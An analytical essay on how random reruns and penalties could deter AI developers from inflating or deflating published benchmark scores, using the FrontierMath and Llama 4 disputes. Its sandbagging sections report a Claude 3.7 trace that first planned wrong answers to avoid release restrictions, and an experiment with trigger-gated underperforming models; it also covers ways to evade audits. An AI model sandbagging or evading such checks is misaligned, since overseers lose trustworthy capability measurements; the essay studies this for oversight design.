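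A high score also has benefits. OpenAI could tell security firms that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and had used two previously unknown flaws during a follow-up test. A developer that deflates its hacking scores gives up this advertising. It also loses some protection, because safeguards prevent attacks for which customers and courts might hold it responsible. The gain from deflation is therefore what the developer saves by not triggering safeguards, minus these two benefits, and for some models it could be negative.

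### Disputed scores

The best-known disputes over published scores concern possible inflation and involve three practices. In a false report, the developer publishes a number it knows its test didn't produce. In a selective report, the developer publishes a real number but leaves out less flattering ones. In a differently configured report, the developer publishes a real number from another version of the model or from a setup that customers don't get. In the inspection game, only a false report counts as a misreport, unless the rules also require the developer to disclose every attempt and the exact configuration.

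In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, published its own result for o3, about 10%. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that OpenAI replied that it had tuned o3 for speed. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, adds that OpenAI's December score came from a pre-release version and that Epoch had since changed the number of problems.

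Good evidence shows that such differences can produce a gap this large without any false report. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a test of abstract puzzles, measured both versions of o3 itself. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the December preview's scores as 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released version was a different model with less computing power available for each answer, and said that the preview's training data had included 75% of the puzzle dataset. The settings don't correspond exactly, but a 35-point drop between two honest measurements makes the 15-point drop on FrontierMath look much less suspicious.

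It doesn't clear up everything, because outsiders couldn't inspect OpenAI's method. When Epoch's figure for a smaller model, o3-mini, also differed from OpenAI's 32%, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of problems. In a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch added that it lacked "full insight into their methods".

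OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and had access to the solutions for all but a 50-problem set that Epoch was still finalising. The Decoder reported a public comment by Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Elliot Glazer, also of Epoch, believed the o3 score was genuine and that OpenAI had "no incentive to lie" about internal results, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for them until its own test was complete. He was in effect claiming that *G*, the gain from misreporting, is zero or less. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Glazer in a much less forgiving account of the arrangement.

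Old scores became even harder to compare with new ones in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath set, then corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. A checker that re-ran an old result on the corrected problems could find a gap that the developer did not cause.

Meta's dispute began in April 2025 with the release of its Llama 4 models. One of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Its score of 1417 came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. Meta's announcement mentioned this so discreetly that the software developer Simon Willison admits in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he missed it at first. LMArena then ranked the released version, which came 32nd according to a user's post quoted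 in TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But Meta didn't point out that the freely available model would get different results.

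Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun also said he had barely worked on the company's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself. Even if he is right, his claim is that the team was selective about which models and configurations it used, not that it made up scores.

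In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how much a company can gain on LMArena just by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4 and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. To measure the advantage, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them on the leaderboard. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

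The gap between the identical copies is due to chance, and the expected gain from picking the best score grows with the number of attempts. The scores had margins of about plus or minus 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of ten identical copies would on average score about 17 points too high, while the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high. Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing among them gains more, though how much more is disputed. Singh and colleagues report the gain in their simulation as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the numbers behind the 100-point claim are unrelated to its site. Several members of Singh's team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though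 they disclose this.

LMArena's main defence is that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. As Willison points out, a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release and keep quiet about the rest. Collecting fresh votes after the choice would remove the part of the winner's score that came from luck, but not any advantage from tuning a model to please voters.

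No evidence in these disputes shows that a developer invented a number. A checker who re-ran Meta's experimental model on the same terms would probably have confirmed its score, because the score was real. Testing the released model would have shown that its score differed, but not whether the developer had lied. A developer can settle that question in advance by disclosing which version it tested, as OpenAI did when it stated beside its Astra results that they came from Daybreak Blue access and not from the version most customers use.

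Few reports are thorough enough for this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers from 0 to 2 on how fully they explained each topic. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but 0.35 for the access and resources behind it and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Brundage and colleagues also warn that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

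Selective reporting also reduces the gain from lying. If a company can legitimately gain 22 points by publishing the best of 27 attempts, falsely claiming a 30-point gain adds only 8 more. Requiring developers to publish every attempt would remove the legitimate option and make lying more tempting, so a checker that introduced this rule would probably need to re-run more results.

### Putting bounds on the gain

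The cost of a release delay is the easiest part of *G* to estimate, because a company's revenue indicates its rough size. Suppose a developer takes in $1 billion a month and keeps half of it after paying to run its models, and reporting its hacking score honestly would delay its next model by one month. The table gives three estimates of what the delay costs and, for each, the rerun probability needed to deter deflation if *F* is $90 million, *d* is 0.8, and a flag eliminates the gain.

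| Assumption | Estimate of *G* | Threshold rerun probability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer loses a whole month's revenue | $1 billion | None is high enough |
| The new model would have added 10% to revenue, and the sales are lost for good | $50 million | 44.6% |
| The new model would have added 2%, and half of those sales only come later | $5 million | 6.6% |

The highest estimate is 200 times the lowest. It is too high for most delays, since customers keep paying for the old model while they wait. But the loss could be larger than this estimate. If a rival released a better model during that month and a tenth of the customers left for a year, the developer would lose $1.2 billion in revenue.

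Restrictions and monitoring may cost the developer more than the delay does, because they continue after the release. At $10 million a month, they would come to $120 million over a year, more than twice the middle estimate for the delay. A checker that looks only at release dates would then badly underestimate *G*.

The warning can't have delayed Astra's release by more than 27 days, because OpenAI first announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level on 7 August and released the model on 3 September. The true delay could be much smaller, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when the model would otherwise have come out, and the company was also tightening security after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gives no cost in dollars in any of its three announcements, so even a good estimate of the delay would leave most of *G* unknown.

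The gain from inflation depends on how many customers a score attracts and how long they believe it. Suppose a false score raises the same developer's revenue by 1%, which is worth $5 million a month after running costs. The developer gains a little over $1 million if outsiders expose the score after a week, and $20 million if they take four months. These times roughly match the two disputes above, since Meta's use of a special version became public almost immediately and Epoch tested o3 nearly four months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI hadn't released o3 for most of that time, though, so any gain would have come more from attention and investment than from sales of the model.

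A developer can gain a lot from investors by inflating a result, but the gain is smaller than the increase in its valuation. Suppose a company worth $100 billion raises $10 billion, and an inflated score makes investors value it 0.1% too highly. Its valuation is then $100 million too high, but its existing owners gain only about $10 million, because they profit only on the shares they sell.

Because these ranges are so wide, it is more practical to start with a rerun probability and work out the largest gain it would deter. In the running example, re-running 12.5% of results deters any misreport worth up to $10 million. The middle estimate puts the cost of a month's delay at $50 million, so a six-day delay costs the developer $10 million. A checker therefore doesn't have to know *G* exactly to see that a 12.5% rerun probability would be too low for a trigger that delays releases by several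 weeks, unless the penalty is far larger than $90 million.

### What holds the gain down

Outsiders can expose a false score without the checker's help. The possible loss from such exposure belongs in *G*, because the developer faces it even without a rerun. If a misreport earns $10 million but has a 15% chance of being exposed without a rerun, at a cost of $90 million, its expected value is minus $3.5 million, and no reruns are needed to deter it. In that case, Glazer would be right about OpenAI's incentives. FrontierMath suits his argument unusually well, because everyone knew that Epoch would run its own test of o3.

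Rivals have the skill and the motive to check one another. The research behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* began when Cohere noticed that LMArena was showing one of Cohere's models to users less often than competitors' models. Cohere asked the organisers why, learned that some companies were testing variants privately, and started to collect data. But rivals have only ordinary user access, so they can't check the versions that matter most for dangerous capabilities, such as unreleased models.

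Users limit inflation because they are disappointed when a model does worse than they expected from its reported score. But they find out gradually, and a customer who has already switched to the model may not switch back. Deflation doesn't disappoint users, and a customer who discovers that a model is better at hacking than the developer claimed may be pleased and have reasons to keep quiet. If the developer has skipped the safeguards, the first clear sign of a false score could be an attack.

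Staff can expose an inflated or deflated result, and the risk grows with the number of people who know. If each person has a 2% chance of speaking out within a year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure that year is 18% with ten people and 64% with fifty. The chances aren't actually independent, since colleagues have similar loyalties, confidentiality agreements and stakes in the company. LeCun spoke about Llama 4 only as he was leaving. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. For the people who produce a score, being sidelined can outweigh anything the company gains from it.

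A few people might be enough to falsify a hacking score for an unreleased model, and rivals and customers could not easily notice. If the chance of exposure were 2% instead of 15%, the same $10 million misreport would still be worth $8.2 million to the developer, so the checker would have to provide nearly all of the deterrence.

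## How likely is a rerun to catch a false report?

Most of the examples so far set the detection power, *d*, at 80%. A checker can estimate *d*, because it depends mainly on the size of the lie and on how much honest runs of the same test differ by chance. If honest runs typically differ by 3 points, a 20-point lie is obvious but a 1-point lie is very hard to detect.

### A test with 500 items

Suppose a model's true score, its average over very many runs, is 70% on a 500-item test. Any single run differs from this by a random amount, whose typical size is called the *standard error*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for items marked right or wrong, √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the score and *n* is the number of items. Here the standard error is 2.05 percentage points. The checker compares its own run with the developer's, and both runs have this error.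 If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(2.05² + 2.05²), or 2.90 points.

Suppose also that the checker accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% and looks only for gaps in the direction that benefits the developer. By chance, an honest gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors in that direction 5% of the time, so the checker flags gaps above 4.8 points. A lie of *m* points moves the average gap from zero to *m*, and the chance of a flag becomes

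*d* = Φ(*m*/2.90 − 1.645),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies less than *x* standard deviations above its mean. For a 5-point lie this is Φ(0.08), or 53%.

The table puts these values into the formula that allows for false alarms, assuming a penalty of $90 million and that a flagged developer loses the whole gain. In the third column, the developer gains $1 million per point. In the last, it gains $10 million at once by getting past a trigger level. "None" again means that misreporting would pay even if the checker re-ran every result.

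| Size of the lie | Detection power | Threshold, $1 million per point | Threshold, $10 million at a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 5% | 30.7% | None |
| 1 point | 10% | 23.2% | None |
| 2 points | 17% | 18.0% | 80.1% |
| 3 points | 27% | 14.5% | 44.2% |
| 5 points | 53% | 10.9% | 20.5% |
| 7 points | 78% | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| 10 points | 96% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 20 points | Almost 100% | 19.0% | 10.5% |

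When the gain grows with the lie, a lie of about 7 points is the easiest to deter. Beyond 10 points, a rerun's chance of catching the lie can hardly rise further, but the gain keeps growing. Very small lies are hard to deter because a 1-point lie raises the risk of a flag only to 10%, from the 5% that an honest developer faces. If the checker re-runs 12.5% of results, lies of about 4 to 12 points aren't worth telling, but smaller and larger ones are.

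To deter even the smallest lies, the checker would have to re-run 31% of results, more than twice the 13.9% in the earlier example where *d* rose in a straight line. Deterring them is probably not worth the money. Re-running 19% of results is enough to deter lies of 20 points, and at that rate the most profitable small lie, of about 1 point, earns the developer only about $180,000 more than honesty.

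### Deflation near a trigger

As before, deflation is hardest to deter when a model scores just above a trigger. The checker has to re-run 44% of results to deter a 3-point deflation and 80% to deter a 2-point one, and even re-running every result would not deter a 1-point one.

A rerun is less likely to catch a false report if the developer could benefit from a false score in either direction, for example because it also uses its hacking scores to attract security firms. To keep false alarms at 5% when checking both directions, the checker can flag only gaps above 5.7 points. This lowers the chance of catching a 3-point deflation to 18% and raises the threshold to about 75%.

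If the checker flagged smaller gaps, with a false-alarm rate of 20%, it would catch 58% of 3-point deflations and have to re-run only 25% of results. But an honest developer's expected loss per result would rise from $2.0 million to $4.5 million.

A regulator can also require safeguards at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous. If it considers models dangerous from a score of 70% but requires safeguards from 65%, the developer of a model that truly scores 70% has to hide more than 5 points to avoid them, and the threshold falls to about 20%. Developers of models that score just above 65% still have a reason to underreport by a point, but the regulator doesn't consider those models dangerous. The drawback is that some harmless models get safeguards they don't need.

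### Ignoring small differences

Checkers may prefer to ignore small gaps. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure to an auditor over 12 rounds. The auditor flags a report only if the gap exceeds the usual statistical margin plus a tolerance, although the paper's experiments set the tolerance to zero.

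In the 500-item example, a tolerance of 2 points raises the gap that the checker flags from 4.8 points to 6.8 and cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%. Large inflations remain almost as easy to deter, as the threshold for a 10-point inflation rises only from 10.9% to 11.6%. But the threshold for a 3-point inflation rises from 14.5% to 36.9%, and a 3-point deflation at a trigger becomes impossible to deter. A tolerance therefore suits tests that developers use mainly for advertising, where a small exaggeration does little harm. On a dangerous-capability test, a developer that knows the tolerance can use it to report a false score just below the trigger.

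### How far apart honest runs fall

According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation scores, scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. But the calculation above overstates the noise if the checker re-runs the same items.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises because a test contains one set of questions and not another equally good set. Wang warns against ignoring data noise, since people usually want to know about a model's general ability and not its score on particular questions. But someone rerunning an evaluation to check a report only wants to know whether the developer's procedure produces the reported score on the same questions, so only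 prediction noise matters.

How much this helps depends on the items. In one of Miller's examples, item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, and prediction noise makes up two thirds of the variance (the squared standard error). If the same share applied to the 500-item test, the standard error of the gap would fall from 2.90 to 2.37 points, and the chance of detecting a 3-point lie would rise from 27% to 35%.

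Repeating the test helps more. If the model answers every item several times and the developer reports the average, the prediction variance is divided by the number of answers per item. With four answers per item in both the original test and the rerun, the checker would catch 81% of 3-point lies. The threshold for a 3-point deflation at a trigger would then be 13%, though each rerun would need four times as many answers. If the developer ran the test only once, the random error in its score remains, and the checker can't catch more than 56% of 3-point lies no matter how often it repeats the test. Requiring developers to report the average of several runs would therefore make reruns more likely to catch a false report.

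Other honest differences don't shrink with more items or more answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that scores depend on the wording of the prompt and on which model does the scoring, and that researchers seldom measure how much. Hardware can matter too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on models that hide their abilities, left out a tic-tac-toe test for two models because time-outs made it slow or gave significantly different results on different machines. If such differences add a random error of 2 points to the 500-item example, a checker that flags gaps above 4.8 points will accuse 9% of honest developers instead of 5%. The checker can estimate this error by running its own test on several setups before it re-runs anyone else's.

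A checker can't fully remove the randomness by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) cites experiments in which runs weren't always identical even at zero temperature with a fixed random seed. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In a true-or-false example from Miller, the expected score rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops to zero. If the developer had tested at the normal temperature and the checker at zero, the checker would see an 8-point gap even though nobody had lied.

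### What a faithful rerun cannot see

A rerun repeats the developer's procedure, including its faults. Four of these faults can make a score misleading even if the rerun reproduces it.

A developer can also mislead by omitting results. It could run the 500-item test five times and report only the best score, which would on average be 2.4 points too high. A single rerun would flag this about one time in six, the same rate as for a 2-point lie. A rerun can't reveal that the developer reported a genuine score from a hand-picked version of the model, as in the Llama 4 dispute, or left out a test entirely. Finding such omissions requires a record of every test the developer ran.

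A rerun on the same items can also miss contamination, where test items have ended up in the model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers will do well in both the original test and the rerun. To detect this, the checker needs fresh items of the same difficulty. Fresh items reintroduce data noise, so the calculation with independent errors applies. With 500 of them, the checker has a 96% chance of flagging a score that memorisation has raised by 10 points, and a 27% chance if it has raised the score by 3 points.

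A rerun is less likely to catch a false report if the test items come in related groups. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times as large as the simple formula gives. If the same were true of the 500-item test, the checker could flag only gaps above about 14.5 points. Even a justified flag wouldn't show that the developer lied, because the developer may not have known that the items were in its training data.

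A low score can also result from weak *elicitation*, meaning too little effort by the developer to draw out what the model can do. Better instructions, software tools or worked examples can all raise a score, and a developer that wants a low hacking score can leave them out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of research that uses language models to label data. The study found that dishonest researchers could have reversed 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt to suit their purpose. Capability tests involve the same choices, although labelling is a different task.

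A checker that tries harder than the developer did will get a higher score, even from many honest developers' models. Taylor and colleagues saw an honest model gain 10 points on a difficult science test after they trained it on a single worked example. That is twice the gap at which the checker in the 500-item example raises an alarm. Unless the rules specify beforehand how much effort a developer must make, the checker can't tell whether a developer who reported a low score lied or just didn't try hard enough.

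### Models that underperform on purpose

The model itself may also be at fault. *Sandbagging* is the concealment of a model's true abilities in a test, and it may happen without the developer's knowledge. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the written reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, in a test whose documentation stated that high biology scores would prevent the model's release. The reasoning at first included a plan to stay below 50% by giving some wrong answers. It then included the possibility that this was a test of ethical behaviour, and the model submitted the correct answers.

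A developer could also train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test. The developer would then report the score the model actually got, and an ordinary rerun would confirm it. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and FAR.AI consider their experiment representative of this kind of malicious developer.

Two teams of three to four people played a game. The red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on at least one test unless their input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages, that were meant to look suspicious. The blue team didn't know which models were which. It had 160 person-hours to study their answers, try different instructions and look for signs of deception in their internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train them.

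In each phase, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers. It also accused all three honest models in the first phase and two of them in the second. In an easier practice game, where the honest models had no odd habits, it had caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model.

Taken literally, these results give a detection power of 50% in all three rounds, with false-alarm rates of 0%, 100% and 67%. At either of the last two rates, reruns couldn't deter anybody. But five models per game are far too few for an estimate, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't offer any statistical guarantees. They also think the blue team probably exaggerated its confidence, because to win it had to be at least 90% sure about each sandbagger.

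The blue team failed to expose the second sandbagger partly because it ran out of time. That model underperformed only on a hacking test, and the team had no time to train any model on that test. After the game, the researchers trained the sandbagger on a single correct example, which raised its score by about 35 points. They think this would have been enough to expose it. Real checkers are likely to face similar limits because there are few specialists.

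Training on one correct example brought out the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, but a checker that cares about the true score may not need proof. If the rules required developers to measure dangerous capabilities after such training, and let the checker repeat the training in its rerun, a developer would gain little by teaching its model to underperform. The checker would need permission to train the model, which most outside evaluators don't have. The method may also work less well on models that have learned to sandbag by themselves, since sandbagging trained in by the red team may be unusually easy to undo.

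### Paying to escape detection

Companies have designed products to defeat tests before. Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode, and Kovařík and colleagues mention smartphones that run faster when they detect a common benchmark. In both cases the tester measured correctly, but the product performed differently for customers.

*Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) models efforts to evade an audit. A problem arises in a company at a random time, and only the company knows about it. An audit is certain to reveal the problem unless the company pays an amount *h* to reduce the chance of discovery to *β*.

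The same two quantities fit into the rerun formula. A developer that has decided to misreport will pay for evasion if

*h* < *p*(*d* − *β*)(*G* + *F*).

Suppose the developer in the running example, with a gain of $10 million and a penalty of $90 million, can reduce the detection power from 80% to 30% for $2 million. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the checker re-runs 13.2% of results. Evasion lowers the developer's risk of a flag from 10.6% to 4.0% and saves it $6.6 million on average, so it is well worth the money. To deter the evasive misreport as well, the rerun probability has to reach

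*p* ≥ (*G* − *h*) / (*β*(*G* + *F*) − *αF*),

which is 31.4%. An evasion method that costs a fifth of the gain therefore more than doubles the number of reruns the checker needs.

As in Distefano and Reito's tax model, a higher penalty makes evasion more attractive, because the right-hand side of the first condition grows with *F*. Wang and colleagues trace this insight to an economics paper by Malik (1990), and Plambeck and Taylor (2016) later found the same effect for companies that audit their suppliers. Wang and colleagues' best policy makes confession cheaper by charging a company that voluntarily reports its problem only part of the cost of fixing it. If evasion always prevents the audit from finding the problem, this payment can't exceed *h*, because the company would otherwise prefer to hide the problem. For reruns, the equivalent would be a small charge for developers that correct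 a false score before the checker finds it.

A fixed audit schedule can be best when evasion is impossible, but if the company can evade audits, the auditor should usually wait for a set period and then audit at a random moment. A fixed schedule then remains best only if evasion is expensive and unreliable and the company can't afford to fix the problem by itself. In the numerical examples by Wang and colleagues, the number of audits first rises as they become harder to evade, because effective audits are worth using in place of generous terms for confession. It then falls because each audit achieves more. The model fits misreporting only loosely, since the problem it describes arises by accident, while a company chooses to report a false score.

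An easier way to lower *d* is to provide less evidence. In one simulation by Burnat and Davidson, a company overstates its figure by 5 points. If the figure is based on 1,000 cases, the auditor's margin is about 3 points and the first audit exposes the company. With only 100 cases, the margin grows to almost 10 points and the auditor never flags the report, even when auditing every round. A developer could do the same by choosing a short test. With 100 items instead of 500, the chance of detecting a 5-point overstatement falls from 53% to 19%. Burnat and Davidson suggest a minimum sample size, which solves this problem but would also penalise honest companies that have few cases.

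Some evasion begins only after the checker has caught the developer once. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a company that, once sanctioned, can redesign its violation so that the regulator has to learn to detect it all over again. If the regulator invests too little in monitoring, it finds more violations and has more work, but the company keeps redesigning and the harm doesn't decrease. Investment has to exceed a certain level before the company will stop when the regulator recognises the violation. That level is higher if the company can use AI to make redesign cheaper. When human reviewers are scarce, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the ability to detect violations, because every false alarm takes up a reviewer's time.

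A checker could face the same problem. It might learn to confirm that the rerun uses the model the developer tested, and the developer might then start tampering with the scoring program instead. If so, a one-off estimate of *d* would soon be too high.

### Randomly drawn private tests

Evasion is easier if the developer knows in advance what the checker will do. Burnat and Davidson simulate a company that reports honestly in the rounds it knows the auditor will check and overstates its figure by 5 points in all others, and the auditor never catches it. If the auditor instead draws 4 of the 12 rounds at random and keeps the draw secret, it catches the company in all 30 simulated runs, whether the company guesses which rounds to be honest in or lies in every round. The simulation favors the auditor by assuming it knows the true figure exactly. It also includes no penalties, so it can't show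 whether the company would stop lying.

An evaluator can also keep the test items secret. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, study an evaluator that wants developers to improve their models broadly but has tests for only some of the abilities that matter. If it announces a fixed set of tasks, developers train for those and neglect the rest. If it announces only that it will draw a task at random from a private collection, a developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator doesn't have.

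The paper is about what developers train for and doesn't consider false reports. But a private test would also make some kinds of evasion harder, because a developer can't train a model to raise or lower its score on items the developer hasn't seen. The checker could re-run the original items to verify the procedure, then run private ones to look for a difference in scores that memorisation or special training might explain.

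The advantage shrinks over time because each round of testing reveals some of the tasks. Truong and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this loss. The limit reaches half its maximum once the number of revealed tasks equals the number of relevant tasks. With 400 relevant tasks and eight revealed per round, it reaches that point after 50 rounds.

Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. If a checker in the 500-item example used only 50 private items, its chance of flagging a score that was 10 points too high would fall from 96% to 43%. The evaluator can make up the loss over time by continually adding tasks for abilities it has neglected. When it does this in simulations based on the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the loss rises at first and later declines. But adding tasks is slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public collection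 of evaluations, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. They also concede that private tests are harder for the public to scrutinise.

Keeping test questions secret helps little if a model underperforms on an entire subject and not just on questions it recognises. One of the sandbagging models made by Taylor and colleagues did badly on several tests, although the red team had not trained it on any questions from those tests. It would probably have scored just as low on new questions of the same kind.

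## How far can a larger penalty replace reruns?

Reruns require scarce specialists, and even a careful rerun misses most small lies. A large penalty takes far fewer of the checker's resources, so the checker could try to re-run fewer results and raise the penalty for each flag.

### Becker's trade-off

Becker argued in 1968 that if offenders are risk neutral, only the product of the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment matters to them. Halving the probability and doubling the fine then leaves the number of offences unchanged but reduces spending on police and courts. Repeating the step saves more money, so Becker concludes that the cheapest policy brings the probability "arbitrarily close to zero" and raises the fine to match. He treats a fine as nearly free for society because somebody else receives what the offender pays, whereas prison harms the prisoner and costs taxpayers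 money.

The table applies this to a checker that receives 1,000 results a year and pays a made-up $50,000 per rerun. As before, the developer gains $10 million from a misreport and loses that gain if flagged, *d* is 80%, and *α* is 5%.

| Rerun probability | Yearly cost of reruns | Penalty needed | Honest result's risk of a flag | Honest developer's average loss per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
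| 50% | $25 million | $16 million | 1 in 40 | $400,000 |
| 12.5% | $6.25 million | $96 million | 1 in 160 | $600,000 |
| 5% | $2.5 million | $256 million | 1 in 400 | $640,000 |
| 1% | $500,000 | $1.3 billion | 1 in 2,000 | $660,000 |

Misreporting is equally unprofitable in every row, and the checker spends 98% less in the last row than in the first. Honest developers lose somewhat more on average, but the losses are very uneven. In the last row, one honest result in 2,000 costs its developer $1.3 billion.

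Becker's point that fines are nearly free also applies to only part of *F*. If a flag delays a release, the developer loses sales and its customers wait, and nobody receives what they lose.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that a punishment should be more severe the less certain it is. Becker agrees if the probability of punishment is fixed, but says an authority that can choose both the probability and the penalty will often want to raise both for a more damaging offence. He therefore doesn't recommend rare checks for every offence. By the same reasoning, hacking scores should be rerun more often than mathematics scores, and a false hacking score should carry a larger penalty.

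### Why a tenfold fine may not deter ten times as much

A company can't lose more than it has. If a start-up is worth $50 million, raising the penalty above that amount adds no deterrence, and the checker still has to re-run at least 22% of the start-up's results to deter a $10 million misreport. This limit hardly matters for the leading developers, which could pay very large fines.

The people who decide to misreport may have less to lose than the company. A manager who would lose his job over a flag loses it whether the company pays $90 million or $900 million, so the larger fine affects him only if it makes the owners supervise him more closely. He may therefore behave like someone who enjoys risk. Becker shows that such people offend more when the probability of punishment is cut and the fine is raised in proportion, so Becker's trade-off would fail for this manager.

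Courts can also prevent a larger penalty from making up for a lower probability of detection. Becker notes that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very high, and *Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment* (2018) reconsiders his result for this reason. Andreoni points out that most models let a government choose the probability and the fine independently, which implies that every offence should carry the maximum penalty. In most countries, however, penalties rise with the severity of the crime.

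Suppose a court would impose a $90 million fine on nine of every ten flagged developers, but a $900 million fine on only one in twenty. Raising the fine tenfold would then cut the expected fine after a flag from $81 million to $45 million. If there are no false alarms, this would raise the threshold rerun probability from 13.7% to 22.7%.

### The same penalty for every lie

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, raises a different objection. If a thief loses his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. To maintain what Stigler calls marginal deterrence, the expected penalty has to rise with the gain. Otherwise, an offender who has decided to break the law will commit the larger offence.

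A fixed penalty can deter a developer from inflating a score by a small amount but leave a larger inflation profitable. In the 500-item test, with a gain of $1 million per point, a penalty of $90 million and a rerun probability of 12.5%, a developer that inflates its score by 10 points loses about $2 million on average. It earns an average of $6.3 million by inflating the score by 20 points and $15 million by inflating it by 30, because the gain keeps growing while the risk of a flag hardly rises beyond 10 points.

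The checker could deter lies of up to 30 points by raising the penalty for every flag to about $220 million, but that would raise an honest developer's average loss per result from about $560,000 to $1.4 million. A better option is to keep the penalty at $90 million for gaps of up to 10 points and add $7 million for each further point. A developer would then lose about $2.5 million on average by telling any lie larger than 10 points. Honest developers would pay almost nothing extra, because chance seldom produces gaps that large.

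A developer that deflates a score gains nothing by lowering it further than necessary, but it might deflate several scores. If the penalty applies once per release, a developer that has falsified its hacking score risks no additional penalty by also falsifying its biology score, although the second lie may make a flag more likely. Penalizing each false result separately avoids this problem.

Penalties can also rise with repetition. Stigler argues that a first offender may have acted almost by accident and is unlikely to repeat the offence, so a heavy penalty isn't necessary. Suppose a developer reports 40 results and the checker re-runs 15% of them. If false alarms are independent, an honest developer has a 26% chance of at least one flag but less than a 4% chance of two or more. A developer that lies about all 40 has a 96% chance of at least two. Reserving the heavy penalty for a second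 flag protects most honest developers and still catches habitual liars. But it does little to deter a single lie, and a developer may need to lie about only one result, such as a hacking score.

### Wrongful penalties and the workable range

According to Stigler, convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces what a person gains by staying innocent. The rerun formula contains the same effect in the term *d* − *α*. Solved for the penalty instead of the rerun probability, the condition for deterrence is

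*F* ≥ *G*(1 − *pd*) / (*p*(*d* − *α*)).

This sets a minimum for the penalty. In a voluntary scheme there is also a maximum, because honest developers can leave. An honest developer's expected loss on each result is *pαF*. If taking part is worth *V* per result, perhaps because it reassures customers or speeds up a release, the developer stays only if

*F* ≤ *V* / (*pα*).

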